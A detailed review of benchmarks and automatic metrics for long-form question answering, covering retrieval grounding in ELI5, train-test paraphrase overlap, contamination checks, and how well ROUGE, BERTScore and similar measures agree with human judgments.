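*LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system found its answer in the right place, which a correct answer on AirQA doesn't show. For every question, the system must identify the relevant papers, locate the evidence in them, and give the answer. A location is a page number, plus the number of the table or figure if there is one. *LitTraceQA* scores each part separately and also reports "joint success", which counts a question only if all three are right.

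One question is how much two methods for controlling robots improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. The answers are 28% on 12 tasks and 42.5% on 4. A system might name both papers and give all four numbers but cite the wrong page for one of them. It would then get full marks for the papers and the answer but fail on joint success. To find where a weaker system goes wrong, researchers can supply the right papers, or the right evidence, and see how much the answer improves.

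The public version has only 55 questions. A larger collection has 4,978, about 65% of which need more than one paper to answer. A language model wrote the questions in the larger collection from the text of the papers, and the answers are either multiple choice or tables. Three other language models then tried to answer each question from memory, and Liu and colleagues kept the questions that at most one model got right. All three models got the robot question wrong, giving believable figures such as 25% on 4 tasks.

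This filter removes questions that are easy to answer without reading. It would have been useful in SciDQA, but it doesn't show that the remaining questions are good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger collection still needs documented human checks and results from systems that can search, so LitTraceQA does not yet show how well any system performs.

Their own examples show why human checks matter. One question is labeled "table", but all four pieces of its evidence come from abstracts. For the robot question, the marked evidence for the 28% value includes the abstract and a figure on the same page, although the abstract alone contains the answer. A system that cited only the abstract would miss part of the expected evidence. The question also names both methods, which makes the papers much easier to find than if someone had only a general idea of what to look for.

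### Who asked, who answered and what can be checked

No design is best on every point:

| Benchmark | Who asked | Who answered | Evidence for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerQA | Reviewers | The paper's authors | Marked passages for 414 of 579 questions |
| SciDQA | Reviewers | The paper's authors, in reply to reviewers | Marked for a subset |
| SPIQA | Mostly Gemini | Mostly Gemini | The relevant figure or table |
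| ScholarQABench | Experts, on request | Experts, for 108 questions | Quotes behind each point, for 100 questions |
| AirQA | Mostly students who had read the paper | The same students | No score for evidence |
| LitTraceQA, larger collection | A language model | A language model | Page, table or figure, with a score of its own |

Only the reviewers are likely to have wanted the answers for their own purposes, and even they are unusual readers. In a sample of 100 PeerQA questions, 12% were requests to justify a decision, which are more natural when deciding whether to accept a paper than when trying to learn from it. Reviews are also public in only a few fields, so both datasets consist mainly of papers on machine learning and NLP.

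So far, the benchmarks with more reliable checking have used shorter answers. SciDQA's answers are long explanations by people who know the work, but most have no marked evidence. AirQA and LitTraceQA can check answers much more strictly because the answers are mostly titles, numbers, choices and tables. Such answers leave out most of what makes long-form question answering difficult.

Questions from actual users would solve the first problem. In nine weeks, 8,219 people asked Scholar QA roughly 30,200 questions and left 2,433 ratings, 85% of them positive. But most of them asked because they did not know the answer, so their ratings are better evidence that a report was useful or well organized than that it was correct.

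## Overlapping questions and unused documents in ELI5

GPT-4o did almost as well on SciDQA without the papers as with them. Researchers had found a similar problem three years earlier in ELI5, where a system at the top of the public rankings scored about the same with random documents as with relevant ones. Most of the ELI5 validation questions they checked also had a close match in the training set.

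### A version of ELI5 with Wikipedia as its source

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) links eleven datasets, including ELI5, to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, so researchers can use a single search index of 5.9 million articles for every task. ELI5 was an awkward fit because Fan and colleagues had rejected Wikipedia for covering too few of ELI5's topics, and no ELI5 question came with a Wikipedia page.

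To find out which questions Wikipedia could answer, Petroni and colleagues showed crowdworkers four passages per question, chosen by four retrieval systems. A passage counted as evidence if at least two of the three people judging it thought it was enough to answer the question. Only 1,507 of 3,000 validation questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions had such evidence, and the KILT version leaves out the others. Its 272,634 training questions have no marked evidence.

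Agreement between the crowdworkers was very low, with a kappa of 0.1, compared with 0.3 for a set of Google search questions. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most passages get the same verdict, but the right page for an ELI5 question is probably often debatable. Petroni and colleagues also acknowledge that other pages may contain the same information.

KILT's main score for ELI5 combines retrieval and writing. An answer gets its ROUGE-L score only if the system ranks the annotated page first, and otherwise it gets zero. If the evidence covers several pages, all of them must be at the top. Suppose a system's answers to three questions have ROUGE-L scores of 30, 20 and 25, but it ranks the right page first only for the second. Its average ROUGE-L is 25, but its combined score is 20/3, or about 6.7.

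Real combined scores were much lower, because no system found the right page very often. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, list these test results, all out of 100. RBG is their own system, and C-REALM is the one that Krishna and colleagues had built a year earlier:

| System | Right page first | ROUGE-L | Combined score |
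|---|---|---|---|
| BART, without retrieval | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| RAG | 11.0 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| BART with DPR retrieval | 10.7 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| C-REALM | 10.7 | 23.2 | 2.4 |
| DPR_kilt_wiki | 14.8 | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| RBG | 10.8 | 24.5 | 2.6 |

(The paper's headings for ROUGE-L and F1 appear to be switched. It lists BART's 20.6 as F1, but Petroni and colleagues report it as ROUGE-L.)

BART's answers were closer to the references without retrieval than with it, but its combined score without retrieval is zero because it returned no pages. DPR_kilt_wiki ranks above C-REALM despite a much lower ROUGE-L because it retrieved the right page more often.

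The combined score also does not show whether a system used the page it found. Krishna and colleagues point out that a team could submit pages from one system and answers from an unrelated one and still score well. Petroni and colleagues had acknowledged that the evidence could come from a different system and that this would be difficult to detect. The problem is smaller for questions with short answers, where the right answer is often a phrase on the right page.

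### Random documents in place of relevant ones

Krishna and colleagues tested this on their own system, which had the highest combined score at the time. Its retriever, C-REALM, picks seven Wikipedia passages. A language model with 486 million parameters takes these passages and the question as input and writes an answer. The researchers first trained this model on books published before 1919, then fine-tuned it on ELI5's training questions, paired with the passages C-REALM found for them.

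They kept the trained system unchanged but replaced the seven passages with random ones from Wikipedia. If the system relied on its passages, the answers should have become clearly worse.

They tried two settings of p, which controls how varied the writing is. The model chooses each word at random from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to p, so a p of 0.6 keeps it closer to its most likely words than a p of 0.9. Volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, then compared the two versions of each answer and chose the one that answered the question better:

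| Result | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with retrieved passages | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| ROUGE-L with random passages | 24.2 | 22.6 |
| Raters preferred retrieved passages | 40% (78 ratings) | 31% (52) |
| Raters preferred random passages | 33% (64) | 37% (63) |
| Tie | 27% (51) | 32% (54) |

Across both settings, raters preferred the answer based on retrieved passages 130 times and the one based on random passages 127 times. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from retrieval, but a large one would have shown up. At p = 0.6, for instance, the ratings are compatible with a true preference for retrieved passages of about 47% to 63%, excluding ties.

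C-REALM usually failed to rank the right page first, which could explain why its passages helped no more than random ones. Krishna and colleagues therefore looked separately at the roughly 23% of questions for which at least one of the seven retrieved passages came from the annotated page. ROUGE-L at p = 0.6 was still about the same for these questions, at 23.7 with the retrieved passages and 23.9 with random ones.

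The experiment also shows that shared words are weak evidence of grounding, since two texts on the same subject share many words even if neither is based on the other. When the system received the retrieved passages, about 34% of the nouns, names and numbers in its answers also appeared in those passages but not in the question. When it received random passages instead, the overlap with the retrieved passages was still 32%.

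### Questions that appear in both sets

The validation questions were supposed to be new to the system. To check this, Krishna and colleagues took 300 of them and used C-REALM to find the seven most similar training questions for each. Three crowdworkers rated each pair as approximately the same question, different questions on similar topics, or neither. The researchers gave each pair its majority rating and also checked the ratings themselves.

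Each validation question was paired with seven training questions. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven was a paraphrase, and every validation question had at least one on a similar topic. Overall, 39.5% of the pairs were paraphrases, an average of nearly three per validation question.

The exact figure is uncertain. Agreement between raters was only fair (a kappa of 0.29), and one wrong judgment among seven was enough to count a question as having a paraphrase. If the raters had wrongly accepted 5% of pairs, about 30% of the questions with no real paraphrase would have been counted as having one. The figure could also be too low, because paraphrases outside the top seven weren't counted, which is why the paper says "at least 81%".

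Automatic methods found less overlap. A classifier trained on pairs of Quora questions found a paraphrase for 46% of the same 300 questions. Even that would be far too much overlap for held-out questions, and Krishna and colleagues say the classifier often missed paraphrases with very different wording. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the problem by comparing sentence embeddings, but found much less overlap than 81%.

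#### Why the original filter missed them

Fan and colleagues had filtered the held-out questions by TF-IDF, which misses paraphrases that use different words. For example, the invented questions "Why do onions make you cry?" and "What causes tears when someone chops an onion?" mean the same thing. Unless the program treats "onion" and "onions" as one word, they share no words and their TF-IDF similarity is zero, so the filter would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set.

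They also checked whether similarity to a training question affected ROUGE, and found "very little effect". But they again measured similarity with TF-IDF, so the questions that seemed least similar could still have had paraphrases in the training set.

The human labels from the overlap study avoid this problem, and they give much the same result for ROUGE-L:

| Validation questions | Right page first | ROUGE-L |
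|---|---|---|
| With a paraphrase in training, by human labels | 14.0% | 24.3 |
| Without one, by human labels | 5.3% | 24.8 |
| With a paraphrase in training, by the classifier | 17.0% | 24.6 |
| Without one, by the classifier | 10.4% | 24.2 |

Fan and colleagues seem to have been right that similar training questions hardly raise ROUGE scores. The overlap may still be a problem, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether an answer is right, and even a random training answer scores 15.5 on the test set.

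Retrieval was better on overlapping questions. C-REALM learned to search by matching ELI5 questions with their answers, so it may have done better on the repeated questions because it was trained on them. The 5.3% in the human-labelled sample is only about three questions, but the classifier's labels cover all 1,507 and show the same pattern.

### Why the system ignored its documents

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the repeated questions made documents unnecessary, because the model could learn the answers during training. In an example that supports this, the system was asked about protecting electronics. Even when given random passages, it generated an answer recommending a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields, as protection from solar flares. The model's only other training was on books from before 1919, so it probably learned this from ELI5.

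A more direct test would compare retrieved and random passages on only the questions without a paraphrase. If the system still did equally well with both, memorized answers could not be the whole explanation. However, the human-labelled sample has only 53 such questions, too few to detect a small difference.

Their other explanation is that Reddit users wrote the answers without seeing the retrieved documents. Only 29% of the nouns, names and numbers in the reference answers also appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question, compared with 15% for random passages. The passages therefore did little to help the model predict the next word of an answer, which is what it was trained to do. Adding them improved its perplexity only from 18.1 to 17.8. Training of this kind does little to teach a model to use its documents, whether or not the questions are new.

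Results from another dataset fit this explanation. Su and colleagues repeated the random-passage experiment with RBG on MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into Bing. ROUGE-L fell from 24.7 to 22.8, below the 23.3 that BART reached with no passages. So fine-tuned systems of that period could learn to depend on documents.

Su and colleagues also looked at questions whose retrieved passages shared a lot of wording with the reference answer (an overlap above 0.6). RBG's ROUGE-L on these questions was 34.4 for MS MARCO, almost ten points above its average there, but 27.5 for ELI5, only about one point above its average. So the ELI5 version of the system made little use of the expected wording even when the passages contained much of it. However, only 109 ELI5 questions met this condition, and the two datasets differ in other ways, perhaps including how often questions are repeated.

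#### Models that had not been trained on ELI5

In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 271 ELI5 questions without fine-tuning either model on the dataset. Each model answered the questions with no documents, with relevant documents from several sources, and with documents retrieved for a different question.

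This time relevant documents changed the answers much more than random ones did. Chen and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to an older model, GPT-2. The perplexity of GPT-3.5's answers was 6.1 without documents and 6.8 with random ones, but 11.6 with documents that WebGPT had found. The researchers suggest that the answers became less predictable because GPT-3.5 copied rare words from the documents.

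That alone does not show that the answers were based on the documents, so annotators compared each answer sentence with the documents for 100 of the questions. They found that the WebGPT documents fully supported 85% of the sentences in GPT-3.5's answers when it had those documents, and 22% when it had none. For Alpaca, the figures were 61% and 23%. The answers written without documents provide a baseline for how much support arises by coincidence or from what the model already knows.

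Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2021 result to the same two causes, unhelpful documents during fine-tuning and repeated questions. Their study can't separate the two, since avoiding fine-tuning on ELI5 removes both. Their models were also much larger and had better documents. In a sample of 20 questions, the WebGPT documents contained enough information to answer 85%. The failure to use documents was therefore found in systems fine-tuned on ELI5, and we can't assume that current models behave the same way.

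### Attempts at repair

Krishna and colleagues recommend that every study of a system with retrieval report what happens when the system receives random documents. To deal with the overlap, they suggest either searching for paraphrases automatically and having people confirm them, or holding out whole subjects, such as all questions about sports. They advise doing this with the full pool of questions. If 81% of the validation questions in the KILT version have a paraphrase in training, removing them would leave fewer than 300 questions.

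ELI5-Category, which holds out whole subjects, also has a second validation set of 2,375 questions with Reddit's "Repost" tag, which marks questions that someone had asked before. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a valid system should perform consistently on this set and the main validation set of 5,446 questions. A much higher score on the reposts would suggest memorization, although reposts could also be easier for other reasons.

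The separation is not perfect because the training set includes 19,312 questions tagged "Other", some of which may overlap with the culture and engineering questions held out for validation and testing. The dataset is described only as "expected to alleviate" the problem, with no measurement of the remaining overlap.

ELI5's creators also prepared a new version of the full dataset with most close paraphrases removed. Mahapatra and colleagues tested an early release and found that similarity scores between training and held-out questions were 13% lower on average, but an average doesn't show how many questions still have a paraphrase. Their own tool for removing overlap automatically was unfinished.

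They also tried to turn the random-document experiment into a score for single answers, using an existing measure called CoCo. It hides the answer's key words wherever they appear in the documents, then calculates how much less likely a language model is to produce them:

CoCo = average of [p(key word | documents) − p(key word | documents with key words hidden)]

grounding = CoCo with retrieved passages − CoCo with random passages

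A grounded answer should have a clearly positive grounding score. Mahapatra and colleagues report a score of −0.147 for one question, why water at room temperature feels colder than the air around it, and take this as confirmation that the answers don't depend on the documents. But an answer that ignored both sets of passages should score close to zero. A clearly negative score could equally mean that the measure doesn't work, and one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

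### From repeated questions to contaminated models

Researchers can search a fine-tuned system's training set for repeated questions, but they usually can't do this with a large language model because its developer has not published the training data. Even models that nobody deliberately fine-tuned on ELI5 may have learned from it. Chen and colleagues chose Alpaca because it wrote the best answers of the open models they tried. They think its answers were probably better because ELI5 was one of the starting points for generating its training data.

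One solution is to use questions that are newer than the model, as Xu and colleagues did. *LFQA-E*, a benchmark for testing automatic judges of long answers, has 1,026 English questions from the ELI5 forum, each collected within six months of being posted. Its 592 Chinese questions come from practice papers for college entrance exams and from postgraduate entrance exams. These came from PDF files that, according to the paper, nobody had put online.

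New questions can end up in the training data of later models. *LFQA-E* first appeared in 2024, and a later revision also tests GPT-5, a 2025 model that may well have been trained on the same Reddit threads. A recent question may also repeat an older one. If most of ELI5's validation questions reworded earlier ones, many of those posted last month probably do too, and a model could have learned the answers from the older threads. Offline exams offer better protection against copied text, but standard exam topics also recur from year to year.

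#### LFQA-E's contamination check

*LFQA-E* checks two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, for signs of memorization. A model that has memorized a text should predict it unusually well, which gives a low perplexity, and should reproduce short runs of its words exactly.

| Model | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Chinese | Exact matches, English | Exact matches, Chinese |
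|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.60 | 11.73 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.70 | 7.21 | 2.5% | 9.3% |

The paper concludes that heavy contamination is unlikely, which is reasonable for these two models. Oddly, the strongest signs of memorization are in Llama's results on the Chinese questions, which were supposedly never online. The paper acknowledges that the number of exact matches is higher than expected but considers it acceptable. The matches may occur because exam answers are formulaic. Llama may also split Chinese text into smaller pieces that are easier to predict, which would lower its perplexity without any memorization. Running the same check on exam papers written after the models' training would help distinguish these explanations.

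The check provides little evidence about contamination in the larger models that *LFQA-E* tests as judges, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, because larger models tend to memorize more. Contamination matters less for judges than for systems that answer questions, since every judge in this benchmark receives the reference answer.

For a benchmark that scores the answers themselves, a check of this kind would have the same limitation as the 2019 TF-IDF filter. It can detect that a model has memorized a text, but not that it was trained on several other explanations of why onions make people cry.

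## What word-overlap and similarity scores measure

New questions don't help much if good answers don't score higher than bad ones. Answers to ELI5 questions were usually scored with ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording. Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L by scoring two kinds of text that don't answer the question, and then answers that people had written.

### Copied questions and human answers

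One of their useless texts was the question itself, copied five times. The other was a random answer from the training set. For a human score, they took the longest Reddit answer to each validation question and compared it with the other Reddit answers to that question. There are about 12 answers per question, and a text's score is its overlap with the one it matches best. These are the results, along with F1, which counts shared words in any order:

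| Text scored | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, a retrieval system | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| BART with DPR retrieval | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | 26.7 |
| C-REALM system | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| The two most similar human answers | 26.2 | 29.5 |

On ROUGE-L, copying the question scored higher than both older retrieval systems, and a random answer did as well as RAG. Krishna and colleagues' C-REALM system scored three points higher than the longest human answer. But when volunteers compared the two answers, they preferred the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time; the rest were ties. In interviews, they said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually went off topic.

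The human score is probably a little low, because Reddit users can read earlier answers in a thread and may decide to add something different, and because the human answer had one fewer reference to match. The ranking also depends on the version of the score. On F1, the longest human answer scores above the system, and the copied question scores below RAG. But the human lead is only 1.1 points, which hardly reflects a preference of 68% to 14%.

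ROUGE-L scores also fall in a narrow range. Only about six points separate the score for copying the question from the score for the most similar pair of human answers, so a system that gains a point or two may not be any better.

### Why useless text scores well

One ELI5 question is how to protect electronics from solar flares. A human answer about grounding and sealing a metal container scored 18.6, while an answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes", picked at random from the training set, scored 19.4.

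Unrelated text can score about as well as a good answer on word overlap because two good answers to an open question, such as "What causes traffic?", may share little besides words like "the" and "when", which appear in almost any English text. Taking the best match among a dozen references raises the score of unrelated text further.

Copying the question scores well for a different reason. An answer about why boats are white will almost certainly contain "boats" and "white", so including those words raises a text's score even if the text explains nothing.

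Length also matters. By the formula for ROUGE-L, an 18-word answer cannot score above (2 × 18) / (18 + 130), or 0.24, against a 130-word reference, even if all its words match. Krishna and colleagues measured the effect by cutting their system's answers short:

| Part of the answer kept | Average length in tokens | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L when repeated to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
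| First fifth | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| First half | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| All of it | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The first 18 tokens outscored RAG's complete answers. Repeating them ten times added less than a point, so padding helps little unless it adds new words. The researchers suspect that their system beat older ones partly because they had first trained it on books, which encouraged longer answers. Answers from a public demo of a similar BART system averaged only 59 words.

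But longer answers do not always score higher. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five small language models with replies on the Reddit forum AskReddit, which averaged 19 words. The two models with the shortest answers, at 12 and 15 words, had the highest ROUGE-L scores (21.1 and 21.8). The other three wrote about 27 to 33 words and scored between 16.7 and 18.1. Answers seem to score better when they are about as long as the references, and developers can adjust answer length to raise their scores. Fan and colleagues, for example, chose the number of sentences in their extractive answers to maximize ROUGE on the validation questions.

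### Scores that go beyond exact words

Krishna and colleagues suggested that a learned measure of shared meaning might work better. Several such measures already existed, mostly for evaluating translations and summaries. They differ in how they work and in what they compare an answer with.

#### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) gives an example of what word matching misses. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", the translation metric BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

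BERTScore compares an answer with a reference, but it does not require the words to be identical. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, so "foreign" and "imported" can get similar lists. The program then finds the closest match for every token in the other text:

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the answer

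precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the reference

The final score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because the program matches tokens one at a time, two sentences that contradict each other can still score well if most of their words correspond.

Raw BERTScores are easy to misread because even unrelated texts score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them with a baseline b, the average score of random pairs of sentences:

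rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.84, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.125. Krishnappa and colleagues' five models had high raw scores, between 85.3 and 86.6 out of 100, but these fell by only one to three points when the researchers swapped in answers to other questions.

#### BLEURT

BLEURT also compares an answer with a reference, but it learns how to score from examples. To train it, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) made about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia passages by replacing words, dropping words, or translating the text into another language and back. They trained BERT to predict how several existing measures, including ROUGE and BERTScore, would score each altered version against the original. Then they trained it on human ratings, mostly of translations.

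This worked well for translation. On data from a 2017 competition, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for BERTScore and 0.48 for BLEU. However, acceptable translations vary much less than acceptable explanations, because a translation has to keep the meaning of the original.

#### BARTScore

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, used the probability that a language model, BART, assigns to one text after reading another:

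BARTScore = Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens, other text)

The idea is that a good answer should be easy to produce from the source or the reference, or should make the reference easy to produce. The direction determines what the score measures. Going from the source document to the answer tests whether the document supports the answer, going from the answer to the reference tests whether the answer covers the reference's content, and going from the answer to the question tests whether the answer is relevant.

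#### RankGen

*RankGen* scores an answer against the question, without a reference answer. Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained the model to turn passages into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a passage's vector has a high dot product with the vector of the text that follows it. They trained it to give lower dot products for other passages from the same document and for machine-written continuations. To score an answer, RankGen treats the question as the opening passage and the answer as its continuation.

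Predictability is an unreliable way to judge a text, because a large version of GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to a human continuation than to a machine-written one only 27% of the time.

#### QAFactEval

QAFactEval compares an answer with its evidence. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, illustrate it with a document that reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets and a summary that reports that they beat the Bucks. The program works in four steps:

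1. It picks out a noun phrase from the summary, here "the Bucks".
2. One model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. Another model answers the question from the document: "the Rockets".
4. A third model rates how well the two answers match. Here the score is only 0.20.

The final score is the average over all the questions. If the document does not answer a question, that question scores zero. The score therefore measures how well the document supports the answer, and an answer that repeats a mistake in the document will score well.

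### How often the scores match human choices

Xu and colleagues tested 12 measures on 3,478 pairs of long answers in which people had already chosen the better answer. Three of the measures were models trained on human preferences between long answers. The other nine, which had no such training, were ROUGE, the five measures above, and three simpler ones. Question likelihood is the probability that a language model assigns to the question given the answer. Self-BLEU measures how much an answer's sentences repeat each other, and GPT-2 perplexity measures how predictable the answer is.

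The pairs came from Xu and colleagues' experts, the WebGPT project, and the volunteers in Krishna and colleagues' study. Some pairs contained a human answer and a model answer, and others contained two model answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the measure gave a higher score to the answer the person preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Measure | Experts | WebGPT, human and model | WebGPT, two models | C-REALM, human and model | C-REALM, two models |
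|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 129 | 637 | 1,923 | 419 | 370 |
| Longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| ROUGE-L | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 61 |
| BLEURT | 62 | 52 | 54 | 42 | 56 |
| Question likelihood | 63 | 58 | 51 | 60 | 61 |
| RankGen | 60 | 58 | 52 | 63 | 54 |
| BARTScore | 60 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 55 |
| QAFactEval | – | 50 | 54 | – | – |
| Self-BLEU | 36 | 50 | 45 | 57 | 48 |
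| GPT-2 perplexity | 60 | 48 | 51 | 28 | 52 |

None of these measures did well in every setting. Question likelihood was the most consistent, at 58% to 63% in four of the settings, but it was barely better than guessing in the largest one. For comparison, two experts picked the same answer 80% of the time, and two WebGPT raters did so 73% of the time.

BERTScore and BLEURT did not solve the problem that Krishna and colleagues had found. In that study's pairs of human and model answers, people chose the human answer 81% of the time, but ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT each matched people's choices less than half the time. BLEURT, at 42%, was slightly worse than ROUGE. Training a measure to recognize good translations evidently doesn't make up for having only a few of the many possible answers as references.

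GPT-2 perplexity did worst on those pairs. Picking the more predictable answer matched people's choices only 28% of the time. Picking the less predictable one would therefore have matched them 72% of the time, better than any other measure in that column. This is consistent with the RankGen experiments, in which GPT-2 gave better scores to machine-written text.

#### The longer answer

Picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, compared with 58% for ROUGE. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the reference-based measures could not score the 20 history pairs, which had no second human answer to serve as a reference. But even if length matched the experts on all 20, it would still have matched them on 62% of the other 109 pairs, the same as BLEURT, the best of the three reference-based measures. ROUGE's 58% is within the range that guessing could produce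 on so few pairs.

Experts may have chosen longer answers partly for their completeness, since a longer answer can cover more of the question and experts gave completeness as one of their reasons. Length predicted preferences no better than guessing for two versions of the C-REALM system, and when WebGPT raters judged whether a human or a model answer was more coherent, they chose the shorter one 62% of the time. Still, any new measure should at least beat length, and none of the nine measures did so in the largest setting.

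#### A narrower question

QAFactEval was useless for predicting which answer people preferred overall, but it was much better at predicting which answer they considered more factual, the task it was designed for. On 149 answer pairs from WebGPT, it matched raters' factuality judgments 69% of the time, compared with 58% for RankGen and BARTScore, 57% for length, and 46% for ROUGE.

This is the best result for any untrained measure on factuality, but Xu and colleagues could test QAFactEval in only one setting because it needs evidence documents. The WebGPT raters judged whether the documents supported the answer, which is also what QAFactEval measures. The result is therefore good evidence that QAFactEval can detect unsupported claims, but weaker evidence that it can detect false ones.

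### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE takes little compute to run on thousands of answers, and it gives the same result every time. This repeatability is an advantage over language-model judges, given that two evaluations of the same OpenScholar system differed by four points. Fan and colleagues found ROUGE useful for ranking related models by their average scores, but did not propose it as a test of single answers.

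A metric that is weak on single pairs of answers can become reliable when averaged over many questions. Suppose a metric gives the better of two answers a higher score only 53% of the time, but its errors are random. If system A gives the better answer to each of 1,000 questions, A has about a 97% chance of scoring higher than system B on most of them. ROUGE's poor results on single pairs therefore do not show that it ranks systems badly. But averaging does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction, such as extra credit for a certain length.

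The evidence from ELI5 partly supports Fan and colleagues. ROUGE-1 ranked their three main abstractive systems in the same order as the crowdworkers, but it ranked the extractive system last of the four, while the crowdworkers ranked it second. Even among abstractive systems, the choice of score matters. A version of the language model that did not receive the documents tied with the multi-task model on ROUGE-L, at 23.1. The crowdworkers did not rate that version, but they rated the version that received the documents very poorly.

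Krishna and colleagues compared two settings of p, which controls how varied the wording is, in a single system. ROUGE-L was almost two points higher at 0.6 than at 0.9. Volunteers preferred the answers at 0.6 for relevance to the question (41% to 30%, with the rest ties), but preferred those at 0.9 for coherence (50% to 27%) and, slightly, for correctness (37% to 30%). A developer who chose p by ROUGE-L would have made the answers more relevant without noticing that they were less coherent.

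*RECOM* also tests whether automatic scores can separate similar models. Krishnappa and colleagues measured the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. BERTScore's precision seemed to distinguish some of their five models fairly well, with a d of up to 0.63, but d fell to 0.09 once they adjusted for length. A measure that compares a single vector for each whole text easily separated real answers from swapped ones (d of about 2) but gave all five models almost the same score.

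They conclude that no measure did both jobs well. However, three LLM judges also found little difference between the five models, and if the models are about equally good, giving them equal scores is correct. The questions asked mainly for opinions, and the models had to answer in under 50 words, so the results may not carry over to long explanations.

ROUGE is therefore a reasonable quick check of whether a small change has broken a system, if the answers stay about the same length. It is poor evidence that one system explains things better than another, especially if the two write in different styles.

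### How much researchers still use it

Word-overlap scores remain common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used some automatic measure, which could be accuracy or F1 rather than a word-overlap score. They found that BLEU and ROUGE persist as main measures, usually alongside newer ones. The share of papers using LLM judges grew from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Judges seem to have replaced some human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43%, more than they have replaced automatic scores.

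Jahan and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evaluation on long-form question answering benchmarks still generally relies on comparing answers with human references. *SF-RAG*, also from 2026, used ROUGE to compare retrieval methods on QASA, although the QASA researchers had found that some of the lowest-scoring answers were correct.

Organizers of new competitions also use it. In LongEval 2026, teams answered scientific questions, and the organizers compared the results with hidden reference answers. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a report by one of the teams, lists ROUGE and BERTScore as the headline measures. The organizers also checked citations and calculated how many expected points, or "nuggets", each answer covered. Another team's report, *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026), gives these results for three versions of its system:

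| Version | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Share of points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule-minilm | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| topic-shift-minilm | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.288 |
| semantic-minilm | 0.160 | 0.157 | 0.291 |

ROUGE-L is almost the same for all three versions, and very slightly higher for the last. But the first version covered about a quarter more of the expected points than either of the others. It also had the highest BERTScore, though only by a small margin. ROUGE should work best for comparing closely related systems from one team, as these are, but its scores did not reflect the largest difference between them.

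Krishnappa and colleagues recommend publishing the score of random answers next to every result. This would help in interpreting the ROUGE-L of 0.16 on LongEval, because an answer picked at random from the training set also scores 0.16 on ELI5. LongEval has different questions and references, so its random-answer score could be higher or lower. Without that score, readers can't tell how much of the 0.16 reflects what the answers say.

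## How crowdworkers and experts judge long answers

Researchers decide whether to trust a score like ROUGE by checking whether it matches people's choices between two answers. This only works if those people can tell which answer is better. They have to read both explanations, often of an unfamiliar subject, spot the wrong claims, notice what is missing, and decide how much each fault matters.

### Judges who don't know the subject

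Krishna and colleagues interviewed some of the 20 volunteers who had compared answers for them. The volunteers, mostly computer science students, found ELI5's wide range of questions interesting but often couldn't tell whether a technical answer was correct. They could look things up, preferably on Wikipedia, but said specialists would be better judges of correctness.

The length of the answers also made them hard to judge. Judges took about two minutes per pair on average, and many pairs needed careful thought. The hardest answers to judge were right in one part and contradictory or repetitive in another, and the system often produced answers like this. For example, its answer about why almost all boats are white starts with a plausible point about cleaning but later claims that many boats have an "airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat. The judge has to decide whether the reasonable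 opening makes up for the nonsense in the middle.

The volunteers said they had trouble judging correctness, but when they compared the system with the longest human answer, 76% of their correctness ratings favoured the human and only 2 of 86 favoured the system. The system's mistakes may have been obvious, or the volunteers may have assumed that a rambling answer was wrong.

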